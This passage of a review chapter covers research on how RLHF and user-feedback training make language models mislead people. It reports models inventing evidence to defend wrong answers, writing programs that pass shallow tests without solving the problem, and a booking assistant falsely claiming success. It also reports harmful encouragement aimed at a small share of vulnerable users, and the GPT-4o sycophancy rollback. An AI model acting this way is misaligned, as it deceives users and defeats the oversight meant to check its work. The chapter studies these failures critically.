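Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on approval for reading comprehension and programming. Approval rose while correctness barely changed. But a later reanalysis found serious faults in the training.

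### Judges with little time

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset built on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question had two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from the APPS benchmark, which has an average of 34 automatic tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

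The researchers used two models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek Coder for programming, and first fine-tuned them on good examples. For reading, they then ran reinforcement learning with two reward models. One was specific to the task and trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected for their debate experiments, while the other was general and trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

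For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as people matched each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between people).

Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading answers. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per question, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read a whole passage. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts. Nobody told either group whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

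| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. In the first row, judges ended up doing worse than chance.

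Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible judges could not have produced this result. The judges also put in no less effort. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The trained models defended their wrong answers better. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was often irrelevant, and an argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and some included convincing made-up statistics or real lines from the passage that did not support the answer.

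Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but after training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the judge's tests. The programs also became harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on their tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the judge spotted the error in the original model's program, which passed 58% of the full set of tests, but missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed only 27%.

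As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the true answers and the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and wrong answers misled judges much less than after training on approval. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### Faults in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to build on this work. When they ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026).

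Chandna and colleagues traced this to two problems. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the trained model's argument, but not the story, so it could not check whether the argument was true. The trained model received only the opening of each story, under a tenth of a typical passage. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether these shortened stories were enough to settle the question, it answered no in 86% to 88% of cases.

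A model trained this way has little chance to learn which answer is correct, but it can still learn which arguments sound convincing. This is like setting the rater's chance of spotting an error to almost zero in the earlier worked example.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. This required switching to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing between two answers.

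To separate the effects of these changes, they restored the shortened stories but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the slight decline in the original run must have depended on the older model or its prompts.

Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out on purpose. Real raters don't have time to check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without access to the article simulates their situation.

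The reply has some merit, because the worry about approval concerns raters who cannot check everything. Most raters can still verify part of what they judge, though. The judges in this study could search the passage for a quotation, and the people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. A reward model with neither the passage nor the tool is therefore a much more extreme case than a hurried person.

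Chandna and colleagues' reanalysis did not repeat the human judging, the training with the task-specific reward model, or the programming training. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same fault, because it never had access to the stories either. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but it doesn't obviously explain why wrong programs passed the judges' own tests.

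Given the reanalysis, the original study is no longer evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more persuasive without making them more accurate. For the reading task, the reanalysis instead suggests that training with a reward model based on general human preferences can improve accuracy when the reward model is given the relevant evidence.

The human results are still informative, because they show that persuasion that works on an automatic judge can evidently transfer to human judges. The reading model learned arguments that scored well with a reward model that could not check them, and these arguments also persuaded people who could check them but had only three minutes.

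The programming result also holds for now. Its reward was a mechanical check, like those developers use for verifiable rewards, but it tested so little that a program could pass without solving the problem.

Nobody has shown that the corrected reading model became less persuasive when wrong. It still got about 28% of questions wrong, and no person judged those answers. A model could become much more accurate while also defending its remaining mistakes more convincingly.

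### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. They say this has already happened in deployed products, but with feedback from ordinary users, which they consider importantly different from paid annotators' ratings.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the main difference between training on annotators' ratings and training on users' ratings is how much the model knows about the rater. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so training only rewards tactics that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in a conversation before they rate the reply, so training on their ratings can reward tactics that work only on certain kinds of people.

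The distinction between annotators and users isn't absolute, because some annotators talk to the model themselves, as the crowdworkers did for HH-RLHF. Developers also don't have to pay users for ratings, so they can collect them continuously and retrain the model on them.

Williams and colleagues tested this with language models playing the users. In each round of training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct talked to these simulated users, who gave some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. An algorithm called KTO then made the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely, and the next round began with the updated model. KTO is convenient for thumbs-up data because, unlike DPO, it doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt.

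One scenario comes close to a direct conflict between approval and competence. A user asks the assistant to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant admitted the failure. After training, the assistant often told users the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of travelling. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts similar behaviour from an assistant that can hide an error message.

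In the other scenarios, the trained model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, played down the risks to users who were undecided about a harmful choice, and strongly agreed with extreme political views. Most of these behaviours were rare in the original safety-trained model, but they appeared within a few rounds of training. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after the same kind of training.

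The researchers then changed the therapy scenario so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. In the main experiment, the users' descriptions hinted at how easily a therapist could convince them, but the result also held when the model was not told that these users were gullible.

Such targeting is hard to detect from average scores. When 2% of users were affected, the model scored the same on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks as it had before training. These scores often changed little even when every user rewarded bad behaviour.

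Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. When GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy scenario, mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

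The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so these experiments show what optimization can do with such feedback, but not how much of it real users give. The 2% result makes this limitation less serious, because even a small minority of such users could be enough for a model to learn harmful behavior.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports an experiment with real users. The researchers trained a reward model to predict when people would leave a "Love" reaction on a message, then trained three versions of an assistant with no weight, a moderate weight or a heavier weight on that model's score. They randomly assigned users to one of the versions, each of which received at least a million prompts. Compared with the version trained without the score, the moderate weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and the heavier weight raised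 it by 28%.

The training seemed to affect mainly the assistant's personality. With the heavier weight, the assistant also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people often respond warmly to a friendly goodbye. The experiment confirms that training on users' reactions can increase approval in a live product, and that strong optimization can damage the conversation. A Love reaction does not show whether an answer was correct, so the increase is little evidence of better accuracy.

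Delaying feedback might help. Someone who has just finished talking to a booking assistant may rate it very differently from someone who has found out at the airport that they have no ticket. *RLHS* (2026) simulates what happens after an answer and collects feedback only once the rater knows the outcome. Models trained this way did better than those trained with ordinary RLHF in human evaluations and on benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, which measures truthfulness. The method depends on the simulation being accurate, which is easier to achieve for a flight booking than for marriage advice.

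### Rubrics that reward agreement

In the rubric experiment at Meta mentioned in the previous section, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for the 20 selected values. Their instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics explicitly rewarded it. The rubric for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

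After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained to emphasize the opposite values. The rate was higher in the first group for all 20 values, by an average of 2.95 percentage points. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at about six points.

A neutral rubric produced 37.9%. About two of the three points therefore came from emphasizing the values and one from emphasizing their opposites.

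The gap also grew with training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and it was still growing when training stopped. This fits the claim that optimization enlarges a bias in the reward.

However, the researchers chose values because they were likely to show the effect. For each of 200 candidate values, they asked whether a judge who strongly prioritized it would choose a sycophantic or an appropriate answer. They then selected the final 20 from those most often linked to the sycophantic choice. The 2.95 points therefore don't estimate how much sycophancy a typical rubric adds.

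Even with this selection, the effect was small compared with the 37.9% that the neutral rubric produced. The experiment used only one small model, so longer training or a larger model might give a different result.

### Sycophancy from pairs that don't favour it

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when the preferred answers are *less* likely to endorse a user's mistakes. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found this in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly and objected to its answers in 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Try again." The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

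The preference pairs did not obviously explain this. Only 4% came from conversations with more than one turn. Just 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and the assistant never wrongly gave in. Across the dataset, when only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the premise was true. Training on data like this should discourage agreement with false beliefs.

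Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to the models that had written the answers. For about half the pairs, OLMo's developers had used a method called delta learning, which treats every answer from a strong model as better than the answer from a weak one, without comparing the two. The strong model was Qwen3-32B and the weak one was Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B writes better answers, but it also abandons correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B when a user objects.

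For pairs like these, the score that best explains the labels is

score = ln(probability that the strong model writes the answer / probability that the weak model writes it)

Training on this score makes the new model more like the strong model and less like the weak one, and not only in answer quality. The pairs contain hardly any objections from users, so the habit of giving in to them must have carried over from differences in ordinary answers. The researchers show that this happens but don't fully explain how.

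Their best evidence comes from reversing the labels. A model trained on the delta-learning pairs with Qwen3-32B's answers preferred gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a model trained with Qwen3-0.6B's answers preferred. Across 15 models they trained on answers from different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

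Training on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers increases sycophancy more than training on the preferred answers alone. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 to imitate only the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much as it did with DPO. Six other methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO did.

Filtering out up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the increase in sycophancy had little effect. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full increase, so the signal is apparently spread thinly over the dataset. Blank and colleagues suggest taking the preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, for example by having an AI judge choose among answers from many models. The developers of Tülu 3 had used a judge this way, and DPO slightly reduced sycophancy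 in their model. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

An increase in sycophancy after preference training therefore does not prove that human or AI raters favoured sycophantic answers. Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly, through Qwen3-32B's own preference training.

Yang and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent effect in the stage-by-stage tests mentioned earlier. In nine comparisons, covering three models on three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, reduced it in four, and left it unchanged in one. Sharma and colleagues' optimization experiments also gave mixed results.

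Both studies found that preference training slightly reduced how often Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers and increased how often OLMo 3 did. OLMo 3's rate rose from 12% to 32% in Blank's test, but only from 60.5% to 63.8% in Yang and colleagues' test. Yang's test used open questions about mathematics and medicine, and its objections grew steadily more forceful and eventually cited sources, so the model already gave in most of the time before preference training. This higher starting point does not fully explain the smaller rise, because preference training multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.5 in Blank's test and by only about 1.15 in Yang's. The measured effect therefore depends heavily on how the user objects and what the question is about.

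Sometimes a later stage of training increased agreement with users more than preference training did. Yang and colleagues also measured how often models sided with users on political, philosophical and other contested questions, where 50% would be neutral. OLMo 3's rate rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% during the next stage, which used verifiable rewards. Blank and colleagues found no comparable increase at that stage in how often the model abandoned correct answers. A mechanical check that tests only whether a sum or program is correct does not discourage a model from echoing users' opinions.

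## Experiments that train models to be warm

Raters could make models less accurate without ever preferring a wrong answer, if they reward friendliness and friendlier models make more mistakes. The evidence that raters reward friendliness is mixed. Researchers have separately tested whether friendliness leads to mistakes, by training models to sound warmer and checking whether their answers get worse.

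Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, so they have no raters or reward model. Their results can show whether training a model to be warm makes it less accurate, but not whether people reward warmth.

### Warmer versions of the same answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. They started with 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats donated by ChatGPT users. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 answers as if the user's closest friend had written it, without changing the facts. They checked 50 of the rewrites, then trained the models to imitate the full set. People rated the trained models' answers as warmer than the original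 models' answers.

The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and medicine. The models wrote free-form answers, which GPT-4o graded. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, the University of Oxford's summary of the study, gives the example of a user asking whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and then said that declassified US documents supported the claim that he escaped.

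The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Training them to be warm raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise, adjusted for differences between models and tasks, was 7.43 points.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the original models'. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap was 5.2 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

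Warm models made 11 points more errors when the user stated a false belief, but sycophancy explains only part of that gap. An earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that the warm models made 7.6 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, so the false belief added about 3.4 points.

### An average of 7 points and a range of "10 to 30"

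According to the abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, and the university's summary presents this as the general result. Figures in the preprint show how that range is consistent with an average increase of 7.43 points. The table gives each model's increase in error rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Question alone | With a false belief | With sadness | With both |
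|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

The error rate rose by at least ten points in only about a third of the full experiment's 90 combinations of model and message, mostly with Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The largest rise was 27.5 points, for Qwen-32B when the user was both sad and mistaken. The range in the abstract therefore describes the worse cases. On questions with nothing added, only Mistral-Small's error rate rose by more than ten points.

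The effect of sadness also varied by model. Sadness made the gap much larger for both Llama models and Qwen-32B, but smaller for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

### Cold training as a control

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for general damage. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

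The most important check was to train three of the models, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o, on cold versions of the same conversations. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced these by removing the warmth from the warm rewrites and making them direct and concise. After cold training, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy, and Llama-70B improved. Across all conditions, the change in error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease.

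If the conversations themselves had caused the damage, cold training should have caused it too. But a direct, concise style might improve accuracy and hide some of that damage. Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions rose by about seven points after cold training, so such a benefit is plausible. For Qwen-32B and GPT-4o, the benefit would have had to cancel the damage almost exactly. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth. They did not train a cold version of Mistral-Small, the model that lost the most accuracy on plain questions after warm training.

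### Training without a change of tone

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) attribute the declines to distribution shift, meaning that training a model on examples that differ from the tasks it later faces can make it worse at those tasks. ShareGPT consists largely of long, varied chats, whereas most tests consist of single questions that require precise answers.

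To test this, they rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, in three versions. The first kept ChatGPT's answers unchanged. The second made every answer warm, using Ibrahim's instructions. The third matched the tone to the topic: direct for facts and code, firm for correcting a user's mistake, professional for medicine and other serious matters, and warm for emotional support. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

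They later built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely, in two versions, one uniformly warm and one with matched tone. The table shows the change in score from the original models in percentage points, averaged across the three models.

| Training answers | School mathematics | Misconceptions | Trivia | Medical knowledge | Belief honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
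| ShareGPT, unchanged | −13 | −7 | −7 | −5 | −3 |
| ShareGPT, all warm | −8 | −6 | −7 | −5 | +5 |
| ShareGPT, matched tone | −6 | −5 | −8 | −4 | +20 |
| Test-like tasks, all warm | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −15 |
| Test-like tasks, matched tone | 0 | −2 | 0 | −3 | +2 |

On misconceptions, trivia and medical knowledge, the models lost about six points on average whether they were trained on ShareGPT's unchanged answers or on warm versions of them. In mathematics, training on the unchanged answers lowered scores more. The effect varied between models. On trivia, for instance, Llama and Qwen3 scored four points lower after training on warm answers than after training on unchanged ones, while DeepSeek scored nine points higher.

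This is a serious objection to any study that compares a warm model only with its untrained original. Ibrahim and colleagues also used cold models trained on the same conversations. But the result shows that fine-tuning on ShareGPT can reduce accuracy by about as much as they attributed to warmth, without any change of tone.

The much smaller losses on the test-like tasks fit the same explanation, but two other differences could have contributed. This dataset had less than a third as many examples, so training had less opportunity to damage the models. Some examples also came from the training sets of the benchmarks used for testing, including those for school mathematics and medical knowledge. Trivia accuracy still held up, though no examples came from the trivia benchmark.

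### Matching tone to the task

The table offers little evidence that matching tone to task protects factual accuracy. With the test-like data, models trained on matched tone did slightly worse on misconceptions and medical knowledge than models trained to be warm throughout. The clear benefit of matching tone was in belief honesty.

Shi and colleagues measured belief honesty with the MASK benchmark, which establishes what a model believes and then pressures the model to contradict that belief, for example by requesting a persuasive article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. Matched tone produced honesty scores 3 to 29 points higher than uniform warmth in all six comparisons, which covered three models and two datasets.

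Training for uniform warmth on the test-like tasks reduced honesty in every model, from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen3 and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. Distribution shift from ShareGPT can't explain these drops, because the examples came from elsewhere.

It is still hard to say that warmth caused these effects. Shi and colleagues did not train models on a version of the test-like data with no particular tone, so they lacked the control that made their ShareGPT experiment informative. In that experiment, the warm models were more honest than those trained on unchanged answers, for all three model families. The matched-tone answers may also have differed in substance, since an answer written to be firm with a mistaken user teaches a model to correct people as well as to sound firm.

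Sycophancy improved much less. Shi and colleagues' test gives the model a user's profile and opinion on philosophy, politics or language research, then asks it to choose an answer. Matched tone on the test-like tasks raised the share of answers that did not side with the user from 3.7% to 9.6% for Llama, the largest improvement of any fine-tuned model, but even that model sided with the user more than 90% of the time. Because nearly every answer was already sycophantic, the test could hardly show whether warmth makes sycophancy worse. It also measures agreement with opinions, so its results can't contradict Ibrahim's finding about false factual beliefs.

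A small experiment on a model's internal activity suggests that warmth and sycophancy overlap but can be partly separated. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, pushed the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model along a direction for each trait. Pushing towards warmth left sycophancy at about 85%, but it raised warmth by only 4.5 points, so it was a weak test of whether warmth increases sycophancy. Pushing away from sycophancy reduced it to 46% but also cut warmth from 61.5% to 26.5%. When they corrected for the overlap and pushed towards warmth and away from sycophancy together, the model kept more of its warmth (43%), with sycophancy at 51.5%.

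### Asking for warmth without training

Instructing a model to be warm is another way to separate the effects of warmth from those of fine-tuning. Instructions don't change the model's weights, so any loss of accuracy must come from the instructions themselves.

Shi and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the friendly instructions Ibrahim and colleagues had used. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 58% on questions about misconceptions, where guessing would score 50%, and from 55% to 43% on medical knowledge. Both tests were multiple choice, so chatty wording could not have made a right answer count as wrong. GPT-4o-mini lost only one to two points on these tests. It lost 11 points on trivia, but that test required an exact match, so a correct answer in different words could have counted as wrong.

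Instructing models to be warm sometimes improved their accuracy. Llama's score on school mathematics rose from 39% to 65%, probably because the long, detailed instructions also helped structure its reasoning. In Ibrahim and colleagues' own test of instructions, Llama-70B became about four points more accurate on plain questions, while Qwen-32B became about four points less accurate. When the user also stated a false belief, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by nine points and Llama-70B's hardly changed.

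The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B was somewhat biased against warmth, because the ordinary instructions told the model to focus on accuracy and the friendly ones did not. Milder instructions that asked for both warmth and accuracy barely changed its score on misconceptions. When Shi and colleagues told the model to be direct about facts and save warmth for emotional topics, it scored 80% on misconceptions and 62% on medical knowledge, both higher than with the ordinary instructions. So telling a model when to be warm can help, at least for a small model that follows such instructions. But the same approach made GPT-4o-mini less empathetic than usual, even in mental health conversations.

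### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Besides their controls, the two main studies differ in the amount of training data and the learning rate. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues but went through them once rather than twice, so their models were trained on about five times as many in total. They also used twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their openly available models, so each training step could change the model more. Both the additional data and the higher learning rate could have increased the general damage from ShareGPT.

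Model size may matter too. Every model that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned had about 8 billion parameters, while Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models. Llama-8B, the one model that both groups trained, was the only one in Ibrahim's study whose MMLU score fell much. Distribution shift may therefore explain more of the damage in small models, while warmth may explain more of it in large ones.

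The tests also differed. Ibrahim and colleagues found losses when models answered in their own words, but mostly not on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice to test misconceptions and medical knowledge, so they could have missed a problem that appears mainly in conversation. They also tested questions with emotional remarks and found no sign that warm training made models more vulnerable to them. The remarks lowered trivia accuracy by five points in the warm version of Llama and four in the original, and by one point in the warm version of DeepSeek and four in the original.

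To decide between the accounts, researchers could prepare four versions of the same conversations: unchanged, paraphrased in a neutral tone, made warmer, and made colder. The neutral paraphrase is necessary because a model that rewrites ChatGPT's old answers may improve or worsen them in ways unrelated to warmth. Researchers would train small and large models on each version with the same settings, once on 1,617 conversations and once on 15,870. They would test every model in free conversation and on multiple-choice questions, with and without sadness and false beliefs in the user's messages.

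If the data cause the harm, all four versions should do similar harm, and the larger dataset should probably do more. If warmth causes it, the warm version should do more harm than the other three at both sizes. Both may well contribute, with any fine-tuning causing some loss and warmth adding to it.

### Rewarding empathy directly

Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to preference training. They used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more likely to give answers that another language model scored highly for empathy. The reward also had a smaller term for general quality, including accuracy, but the scoring model had no correct answers for comparison.

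After 500 training steps, the model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its accuracy on trivia fell from 35% to 29%, and its belief honesty fell from 26% to 20%. Its scores on school mathematics and misconceptions did not change, and its medical knowledge score rose by two points.

The losses on trivia and honesty fit the idea that rewarding empathy reduces accuracy, but the evidence is weak. The experiment covered one model and one training run. MASK has only 125 prompts, so a six-point fall means seven or eight more failures, which could easily be due to chance. Shi and colleagues also did not run the same reinforcement learning with a reward unrelated to empathy, so some of the losses may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the empathy reward.

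*RLVER* (2025) reports a much larger gain in empathy from a different reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct talked to simulated users whose mood, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed after each reply. Their final mood was the reward for the whole conversation. The model's average score on a benchmark of such conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the leading models. Because the benchmark used the same kind of simulated user as training, some of the gain may reflect skill at pleasing that simulator. The model also improved in everyday small talk, from 37.8 to 62.1.

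The model's other abilities changed little. Its mathematics score fell from 77.8 to 76.6, instruction following fell from 70.4 to 68.6, and coding rose from 26.7 to 28.0. Training on a user's feelings can therefore produce a large gain in social skill without much damage to mathematics or code. However, Ibrahim's warm models also kept their mathematics scores while making more factual errors, and *RLVER* did not test factual recall or false beliefs. Meta's experiment with value rubrics did test for inappropriate agreement, which increased when the rubrics emphasized values such as supportiveness.

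## Sycophancy in deployed systems

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that many users had complained that the model flattered them and praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. OpenAI explained what happened in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer analysis, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

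### How the update went wrong

OpenAI trains each new version of GPT-4o on several reward signals at once. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, follows the company's written guidelines for model behaviour, and is liked by users. Each release combines many small changes that OpenAI has tested separately.

The April release combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". ChatGPT's memory of users also made sycophancy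 worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

Neither account gives the weights of the signals, but a hypothetical example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction 0.4 points above an agreeing answer, thumbs ratings score the agreeing answer 0.8 points above the correction, and training uses a weighted average of the two. If thumbs ratings have 20% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.16 points. Raising their weight to 30% cuts that lead to 0.04 points, and raising it to 40% puts the agreeing answer ahead by 0.08. If a model starts by agreeing 30% of the time, training at β = 5 would lower agreement to 16% and 26% at the first two weights, but raise it to 39% at the third.

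OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because the model had been trained partly to earn thumbs-ups, the A/B test was unlikely to show that the ratings were misleading.

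Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company weighed good metrics against the testers' vague unease and released the model because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

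The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try models before release, and collect feedback that emphasizes long-term satisfaction.

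### What the incident is evidence for

The incident is strong evidence that approval signals can mislead a developer. They misled OpenAI twice, first as a training reward and then as a reason to release the model. The users were real, unlike the simulated ones in many of the training experiments, and OpenAI had every reason to want the signals to work. According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

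OpenAI's update is much weaker evidence about how large the effect usually is. OpenAI has not published how often the model was sycophantic before or after the update, or by what margin trial users preferred the new model. It also made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The earlier experiment with "Love" reactions is more useful for this purpose, because it compared versions trained with different weights on a single signal.

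The case is also famous because it went wrong. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and updates that cause no trouble attract little attention. Nor can the size of the effect be judged from the number of complaints. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even one complaint per thousand users would have produced half a million.

The incident is also not evidence that the model became less competent. OpenAI's offline tests included mathematics and coding, and the company reported no decline in either.

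### Yielding and coldness in recent models

Many tests of sycophancy use a single message or a fixed script. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays the user in longer conversations of five user messages and five assistant replies. The simulated user follows a plan but adapts it to what the assistant writes, for example by repeating a request, citing personal experience or pushing back.

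They scored yielding and coldness separately, because a test that measures only yielding would count a dismissive model as an improvement. Suppose a user insists that the earth is flat and adds that friends just humiliated them for saying it. An assistant that agrees has yielded, while one that lectures them on physics and ignores the humiliation is cold.

Yielding here includes abandoning a well-supported position without new evidence, weighing evidence one-sidedly and giving undeserved praise. Coldness mainly means ignoring or misrepresenting what users say about their feelings and circumstances. Another language model judged 390 conversations for yielding and 110 for coldness. The table shows how often each assistant failed, with an ordinary system prompt and then with one that told it to prioritize accuracy.

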